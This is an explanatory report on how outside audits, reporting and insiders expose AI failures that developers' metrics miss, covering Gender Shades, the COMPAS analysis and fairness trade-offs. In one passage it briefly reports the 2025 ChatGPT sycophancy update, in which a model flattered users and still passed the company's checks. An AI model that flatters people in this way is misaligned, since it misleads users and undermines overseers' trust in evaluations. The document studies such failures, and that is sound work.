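# How outside audits, journalism and whistleblowers expose AI failures that company metrics miss

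## How an AI failure stays out of the measurements its developer watches

A metric-invisible failure is a harmful fault in an AI system that does not worsen the measurements its developer watches. The system may be on sale to the public or used only inside the company that built it. Such faults tend to become known, if at all, through an outside channel, meaning a route other than the developer's own monitoring and reporting. Outside researchers test the system, reporters investigate it, or someone who works at the company discloses the problem.

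### What developers measure

Most developers begin with a test set, made up of examples with known answers that they hold back from training. The usual headline figure is the share of those examples that the system gets right. Once the system is running, they track response times, error rates, how often people come back, revenue and complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on a new version of ChatGPT at the time. The company ran offline tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experienced staff talk with the model at length, and ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

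Evidence on the rest of the industry is patchier. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 39 of them websites of monitoring tools. The sources most often covered speed, errors, cost, safety and shifts in the statistics of a model's inputs and outputs. Fewer covered fairness or the effect on users or on the business, and none covered a whole system from incoming data to final use. The review shows what vendors sell and researchers propose, which is not quite the same as what companies do. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers company practice, using seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online retailers. Six of the seven groups tracked summary statistics of their model's predictions, but only four tracked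 outcomes such as customer satisfaction or prevented losses. Many models get no monitoring at all. Practitioners' answers in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) put the monitored share of deployed models below 40%.

Ordinary software often crashes and leaves an error log when something breaks, but a machine-learning system that goes wrong usually keeps returning answers in the right format and at the normal speed. One team in the focus groups took some months to notice that a filter in its own pipeline was discarding a quarter of its data, even though nobody was hiding the fault and the team had every reason to want to find it.

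### Five causes

A fault can escape these measurements in at least five ways, and a single system can suffer from more than one.

Averaging is the simplest way for a failure to stay hidden. An overall accuracy figure mostly reflects the largest groups in the test set, so it barely moves when a system fails a small group badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that looked good overall at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays but did far worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Those were the patients whose lives were still at risk. Developers can report accuracy group by group, but only for groups that somebody has thought of and recorded. Four of the seven focus groups did break their figures down, mostly by categories that matter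 to a business, such as geography or market segment. Reviewing the model's mistakes by hand can reveal groups that nobody had listed, which is how the chest-drain problem was found, but it depends on a reviewer spotting the pattern. Serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, so the average may well hide failures in the group they would harm most.

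A proxy target is a quantity that developers train a system to predict, in place of the one that matters, because it is easy to record. If a hospital looks for patients who need extra care by using a model that predicts medical spending, it will miss people who are ill but seldom get treatment. This is hard to catch because the test set has the same flaw as the training data. The developer compares predicted spending with actual spending, and the model gets an excellent score. Splitting the score by group need not help, since a model can predict spending equally well for every group and still misjudge need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), which also discusses rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, notes that good performance on the proxy does not guarantee accuracy on the true target when the mismatch between them is not random. In *On the Inequity of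 Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer judge racial bias that arises this way harder to detect than the other kinds in the literature.

A company's metrics can also miss harm to people who don't use its product, because ratings, usage and most complaints come from users, and revenue comes from customers. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that had no explicit way to hear from non-users affected by its routes. Incentives make this worse. Bias in pretrial risk assessments is more likely to hurt the accused than the software's buyer, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accordingly predicts that companies will spend too little on preventing harms to third parties. Safeguards can miss non-users too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe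 in Practice* (2026) observes that when an app generates fake nude images of somebody's classmates, controls that act on the user cannot address the harm, because the girls in the pictures never used the app.

Sometimes the information that would reveal an error never exists. A lender that turns an applicant down will not learn whether that person would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a bad loan shows up as a loss in the lender's own accounts, whereas the harm from a wrongful refusal falls mostly on the applicant and nobody can observe it. In lending, at least, the errors that the company can count are the ones that cost it money. A company can get around this by leaving a small share of cases alone and seeing what happens without the system's intervention. Two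 of the focus groups that Leest and colleagues held did this, while two others said that regulation or business risk ruled it out.

The last cause is testing that differs from real use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to three large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots). On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the models' help did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the gap may have changed, but the findings about testing will probably hold for longer. The models' scores on questions in the style of medical licensing exams were largely uncorrelated with how people fared when using them, and simulated patients, played by another language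 model, predicted those results only weakly.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes missed failures to the unstated assumptions that connect a benchmark, or standard test, to its use, rather than to bad benchmarks. It argues that some of these assumptions could not be settled by any benchmark, however well designed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the underlying habit of treating a convenient score as a valid measure of something complicated without evidence that it is one. On either account, a higher score does not necessarily mean a safer product, and a developer who watches only the score cannot tell whether it does.

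### Not knowing, and knowing without acting

Discussions of these failures often conflate those the developer does not know about with those it does, though the two call for different remedies. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of the first kind, in which a product team spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team may not have had the background to know where to look, and some behaviour appears, or looks harmful, only in a particular setting. Outside expertise does not fully solve this problem. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), expert-led audits often miss serious problems that everyday users quickly notice.

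In the other situation, some staff know about the failure, but the metrics that drive decisions don't reflect what they know. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their employers based decisions on a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and anyone who wanted to slow a product down had to argue in terms of those metrics. One interviewee, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product unrestrained than by restraining it, but never saw evidence that strong. A launch needed only the ordinary metrics to look good. Product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describe similar pressure, with promotions and rewards that depend on shipping.

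The interviews provide evidence of how this happens, but they can't establish how common it is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25 interviewees, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

It can be unclear whether a company knows about a failure. A director interviewed by Ali and colleagues said they had never come across a fairness problem around a launch and that "issues like that rarely surface" at a well-managed company, although academics had publicly criticised the director's own company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Sometimes staff have only a hunch. Before an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because test results were good and users were happy.

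Whether anyone at the company knows about a fault limits which outside channels can expose it. If nobody knows, an insider has nothing to disclose, and somebody has to discover the fault by testing or by studying what happened to the people affected. If staff do know, their documents and testimony may be the quickest way to expose it, since an outsider starting from scratch could spend months establishing what an internal memo already contains.

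### The outside channels and the five steps to exposure

An external audit is a systematic test or review of an AI system or its developer by people who do not work for the developer. The Gender Shades study, for example, compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis products across groups of people. Journalists do similar work under different constraints. Reporters at ProPublica used public records to check COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Insiders can reveal what the company itself found, which auditors and journalists cannot easily obtain. A former Facebook employee, for instance, was the source of the internal documents that became public in 2021. Ordinary users often start the process of exposing a failure, but they usually need the help of auditors, journalists or insiders, or of many other users, to take it further.

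Whichever the channel, it has to complete five steps.

1. The fault leaves a trace. This may be a wrong output on a screen, a court file, a hospital bill or an email between colleagues. A wrongly refused loan leaves a record of the refusal, but none of the repayment that would have followed.

2. Someone outside the company's monitoring can reach the trace. Anybody can query a public website. Hardly anybody can open a hospital's patient records or read a firm's internal messages, and those who can may have signed an agreement not to talk.

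3. That person recognises it as a fault. One odd result looks like chance, and a person who sees only their own result may have nothing to compare it with.

4. They prove it. Proof usually takes enough cases to rule out coincidence and a comparison that rules out innocent explanations. When Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping of photographs favoured white faces, they posted tests and counter-tests, building on one another's findings.

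5. Somebody with power over the system responds. That could be the developer, a customer or a regulator. Publication does not guarantee it, and neither does a formal audit: in an earlier survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that the organisation under audit did not carry out.

Shen and colleagues divide the audits that users carry out into four phases: starting, raising awareness, testing a hypothesis, and remedy. An outside channel that fails at any of these phases leaves the fault in place. Their scheme can begin when a user notices a problem, because the user already has the output. Researchers and reporters often have to fight to get the output, and much of what they can prove depends on the kind of access they get.

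Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that an audit needs at least this much, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. It also works the same way however the system is built. But the auditor sees only how the system handles the inputs they thought to try.

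White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity of its layers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that this allows an auditor to mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret its workings more thoroughly, and fine-tune it to see what behaviour a little more training brings out. They distinguish this from "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training methods and data, the documentation and the results of the developer's internal evaluations. When some of the staff already know about a fault, those results may be more useful to an auditor than the weights.

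Detecting several of the five causes requires records about people, which the developer, its customers or a public authority usually holds. A model's weights don't show who would have repaid a refused loan, or how ill the patients with low medical bills really were.

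## Testing a system from outside through its inputs and outputs

An auditor with only black-box access can still build a test set that the developer lacks, run it through the product as a customer would, and count the mistakes. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face-analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). That experience led to the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which measured how accurately commercial software classified faces as male or female and whether its accuracy depended on skin colour.

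### A new set of faces

Existing face datasets were poorly suited to the question. IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin. Only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a single mistake would have moved that group's error rate by more than four percentage points. Adience, a larger benchmark for gender classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru had to label skin type in both datasets before they could describe the imbalance.

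They then built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. These six parliaments also had a high share of women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The finished set was 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned.

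Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin by the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Racial categories would have been less precise, because skin colour varies widely within them and their definitions differ between countries. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of labels that were off by one. They judged each person's sex by name, title and appearance. The products' only labels were "male" and "female", so the study could not test how the products treat people who fit neither.

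In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three sold gender classification through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a photograph and get back a label. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation or described its training data.

| Group | Share of parliamentarians | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
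|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The error rates all come from the parliamentarians' portraits. The 6.0% Face++ error rate for lighter-skinned women is probably a misprint. With that figure, the four Face++ rates average 9.2% rather than the 10.0% the paper reports, and a rate between 9% and 10% for this group would fit the paper's other totals better. This doesn't affect the main finding. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set and more than 60% of each product's mistakes.

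Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have understated the problem. IBM's product misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Image quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans alone, whose portraits were of consistent quality and who included people of both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women were much the same, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest the cause may be that dark skin goes along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data, but they could not check because they had no access to that data.

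The paper gives no margins of error, but readers can calculate them from the group sizes. Darker-skinned women were the smallest group, with about 271 people. IBM's 34.7% error rate for this group has a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points, and Microsoft's 20.8% has one of about 4.8 points. Chance can't explain the gap between these rates and those for lighter-skinned men, which were all below 1%.

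Error rates for smaller subgroups are much less reliable. IBM's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only about 27 of them, and a true error rate of 10% could produce the same result. The 47% error rate that Buolamwini gave Congress for some women with the darkest skin calls for similar caution. The margins of error also account only for chance and assume that the parliamentarians were a random sample, which they were not. Official portraits are easier to classify than most photographs, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled images.

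### How the mix of faces changes the score

IBM's results show how much an overall score depends on who is in the test set. Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the parliamentarians and adding up the results gives

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%,

which matches the overall figure in the paper. With the group shares from IJB-A, the same four error rates give

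0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%.

Both calculations use the same product, with the same error rate for each group, but the overall error rate is less than half as high on the older mix. Suppose a new version had doubled the error rate for darker-skinned women to 69.4%, which is worse than random guessing. On the IJB-A mix, the overall error rate would have risen only from 5.1% to 6.6%. A team watching that number might have attributed the increase to something minor.

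The 5.1% figure isolates the effect of the demographic mix. It does not estimate how IBM's product would have scored on IJB-A, whose photographs vary more in pose and lighting. Nobody outside IBM knew what mix the company used in its own tests, though skewed sets were the norm. IBM's own researchers compared seven prominent face datasets and found that the share of darker-skinned faces ranged from 5.4% to 35.6%, a comparison Buolamwini reproduced for Congress.

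### What the companies did

The auditors borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the vendor privately before they publish. In December 2017 they sent the three companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed. They published the version with names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

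In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini used the same portraits to test new versions of the systems from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. They reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy also improved at all three companies, so they had not narrowed the gap by making results worse for everyone else.

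The follow-up also covered two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the system from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier.

Being named may have led the companies to improve, but the evidence is limited. The timing fits, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and two companies are a small comparison group. The improvement may also have been narrower than it looks. Although the auditors hadn't given the companies the portraits, the paper contained enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the set and tune a product to it. In a test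 in October 2019 by Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of half a point or less on gender but about 29 points on age, which suggests that repairs can be limited to the audited task.

The companies' responses varied as much as their results. IBM's chief scientist told the Associated Press that he had replied to Buolamwini "pretty much right away" and described a fruitful relationship, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Microsoft declined to comment, and Megvii did not immediately respond. IBM also released a database of a million faces to help developers address the bias. It took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the people in them had never agreed to this use. Raji and colleagues warn that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect,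 and a rush to collect more dark-skinned faces could cause such harm.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up study in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud-computing division, AWS. Wood's main complaint was that the study had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Police used facial recognition to look for suspects. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accused newspapers of confusing the two.

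Labelling gender is a different task from identifying a person, so a 31% error rate in the first does not mean that police would misidentify 31% of suspects. But Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* covers an open letter in which 26 researchers argued that bias in one system was a reason to worry about the other. They included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These results support the researchers' worry for the industry as a whole, though they don't provide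 an error rate for Rekognition.

Wood also objected that the study did not state its confidence threshold, the level below which a user ignores the software's answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police work. The auditors had applied no threshold and accepted whichever label the software favoured. The choice of threshold can change the result a great deal. IBM, in its own version of the audit, counted only answers above 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside test of the updated product found 16.97%.

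Neither number is wrong, but a high threshold removes low-confidence results, and in the original study the confidence scores from IBM's product were lowest for darker-skinned women. A fair report would have to include how many people in each group the threshold excluded. Customers also did not necessarily use the threshold Amazon recommended. A sheriff's office in Oregon told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

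Amazon also objected that the evidence was out of date. It had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the audit but before publication, and its own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in gender classification between six ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes stay on old versions, and that Amazon had said too little about its images for anyone to judge the test. Ethnicity is also a poor substitute for skin type, according to the open letter. Amazon was right that the audit did not cover the version it was selling by January 2019, but customers had been using the faulty version until a few months before. The auditors had made their data available under licence, so outsiders could check their result much more easily than Amazon's.

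In June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed its use. The audits had given campaigners evidence to cite, but with so much else going on, it is hard to say how much they contributed to these decisions.

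Later tests still found gaps. *Two-Face* (2021) ran altered photographs through several commercial systems, and most of the results favoured men. The largest gaps were at Amazon and Face++, on faces altered to look like newsprint, while Microsoft's product had no gender-detection gap on one of the datasets. All of these figures are at least five years old, and the companies have had ample time to replace the versions tested. The figures are evidence of what this kind of audit can find, but not of how products on sale today perform.

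### Related methods

Gender Shades tested components directly, from the position of a software developer who buys them. The auditors did not have to guess which part of a finished app had caused a mistake, but their tests could not show what happened to the people an app was used on. Other black-box methods test systems from the user's position.

An auditor can set up paired test accounts that are alike except for one characteristic, such as sex, and compare what each is offered. Similar tests of employers and landlords have long used matched applications. The method suits systems that treat people differently according to who they seem to be, such as those that choose adverts or set prices. It can require many accounts. For example, an auditor needs roughly 700 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between offer rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

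Auditors can also write a program that submits many queries and saves the answers. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, includes an audit that compared Google's image search results with US statistics and found that women were consistently underrepresented. Automated collection is cheap, and auditors can repeat it to check for changes, but the results may differ from what real users see if the system personalises its answers.

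Audits by users, such as the tests Twitter users ran on the site's photo cropping, avoid that problem because they draw on what people have been shown. But people choose whether to take part, and those who have had a bad experience are more likely to. Their reports can therefore establish that a fault exists but give little idea of how common it is.

Auditors can test language models in the same way, although free text is harder to score than a one-word label, and a model may give different answers to the same question. The medical-advice study by Bean and colleagues was a black-box test of this kind, and it found the failure only because it also tested the models with members of the public using them.

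### What a black-box test requires

All of these methods require access to the system. Anyone could send photographs to the three companies' products in 2017, but a system that runs only inside a hospital, a police force or an AI company has no public interface. A vendor can also change or withdraw an interface, as IBM did when it left the market and shut down the service that the auditors had tested.

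The auditor also needs some idea of what to look for. Buolamwini had a suspicion from her own experience, so she knew which faces to collect. An auditor without a suspicion has to sample at random, which works badly for rare faults. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 30,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Access to a model's internals may help narrow the search. Faults that appear only under particular conditions are even harder to find, because ordinary queries won't reveal them if those conditions never come up.

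Finally, the auditor needs a right answer to compare with the system's output. For the parliamentarians this was easy, since their names and titles were already on public record. It is much harder when the system makes a prediction. An auditor with access to COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, could enter any number of invented defendants and see how the score changed. But invented defendants have no later record to check the scores against, so to test accuracy the auditor has to find out what happened to real ones.

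## Using public records to check an algorithm's predictions

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, traced what had happened to more than 7,000 defendants with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that rates people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. Its 137-item questionnaire is filled in from the defendant's answers or from criminal records. The items include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but not the defendant's race.

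Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges elsewhere saw them at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes a Wisconsin man, Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal of one year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison instead.

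In 2009 Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan and two colleagues reported that the company's product had an AUC of 68% on a sample of 2,328 people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. By this measure, the tool was mediocre but worked about equally well for both groups. But AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, and doesn't measure which mistakes follow once a court treats some scores as high.

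Few others had checked the risk scores. New York State had used them for about a decade when it published an evaluation in 2012. The evaluation covered more than 16,000 probationers but did not examine race. Wisconsin had not completed a statistical validation of the scores by 2016. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, asked the federal sentencing commission to study whether risk scores were biased, but it did not start a study.

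### From a records request to error rates

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) say they chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, 11,757 of whom were awaiting trial. The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They also obtained jail and prison records.

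ProPublica matched Northpointe's COMPAS risk scores to criminal records by name and date of birth because the two datasets had no common identifier. A check of 400 random cases found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, following the definition in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count.

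For the main comparison, they kept 7,214 people and treated scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions that the person would reoffend. Below, "flagged" means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
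| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffended. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the tool had flagged, which is 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool had not flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend.

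COMPAS was wrong about a similar share of Black and white defendants (36% and 33%), but its errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often failed to flag white defendants.

Differences in criminal history account for some of this, though apparently not all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge reduced that to 1.72. The adjustment depends on modelling the shape of each factor's effect correctly, which is difficult when the formula is secret. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal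 Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) argues that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way and that the secrecy led to errors in ProPublica's own analysis. If an adjustment uses the wrong curve for age, some of the effect of being young can be mistaken for an effect of race.

### The reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company found that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had reoffended, so a flag was, if anything, slightly more likely to be mistaken when the defendant was white. These percentages are the flag's positive predictive value (PPV) for each group. Equal PPV in both groups is called predictive parity, and COMPAS came close to it.

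In September 2016, the criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of whom worked at the administrative office of the federal courts, published a sharper attack on ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* tested the scores for calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend equally often whichever group they belong to. Using 5,278 of ProPublica's cases, the researchers found new arrests among 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low-risk category, 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high one. The scores also ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders about equally well in both groups (AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black ones). The researchers concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race.

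They also objected that Northpointe designed COMPAS to sort people into three bands of probability, while ProPublica had reduced these to a yes-or-no prediction and counted medium scores as yes. Counting only scores of 8 or more as yes lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio between the two rates then grows from about two to almost three, so the choice of cut-off did not create the disparity.

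Another objection was that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica had tested it on people awaiting trial. That is a fair point about the product, but Broward County used the scale on people awaiting trial, and ProPublica was testing the county's use of it.

Flores and colleagues had a stronger objection to one of ProPublica's secondary results. The reporters had interpreted a statistical test as showing a difference between the groups, but its p-value was 0.0578, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though the sample had more than 10,000 people. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded a different error, that four of the 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time intervals, but said this did not affect the outcome.

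### Why the two standards conflict

Both sides had counted correctly in the main comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the now-standard account that both were right because they measured different things, and that the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when the groups have different base rates. Chouldechova showed why with a short piece of algebra.

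Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR).

The number who do not reoffend is (1 − p)N, and the tool flags a share FPR of those, so

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR.

PPV is the true positives divided by everyone flagged. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two lines above and solving for FPR gives

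FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group, whoever or whatever makes it. ProPublica's figures give

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 0.235,

which are the false positive rates in the table. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, differs between the groups, and the tool has no control over it. If PPV and FNR were identical in both groups, the Black false positive rate would still be 1.059/0.649, or about 1.6 times, the white one. Giving both groups the PPV and FNR of the whole sample, for example, produces false positive rates of 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would survive in a tool that met Northpointe's standard exactly and also missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

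A designer could remove the gap in false positive rates by letting the tool miss more Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova calculates that, with positive predictive value held at the white level of 59.1%, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. A designer could instead give up predictive parity. If both groups had the error rates of the whole sample, 32% false positives and 37% false negatives, a flagged Black defendant would have a 67% chance of reoffending and a flagged white defendant a 56% chance. A judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

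Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores with no cut-off. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend; equal average scores across the two groups for people who reoffend; and equal average scores across the two groups for people who do not.

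The proof can be short. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate p. Call the average score of reoffenders y and that of everyone else x. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judges, so scrapping the algorithm would not remove the conflict.

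### Which standard matters

Algebra alone can't determine which standard a court should want. The case for ProPublica's standard is clearest when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the minimum were no jail and the maximum were 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would, through no fault of their own, serve an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants who also would not have.

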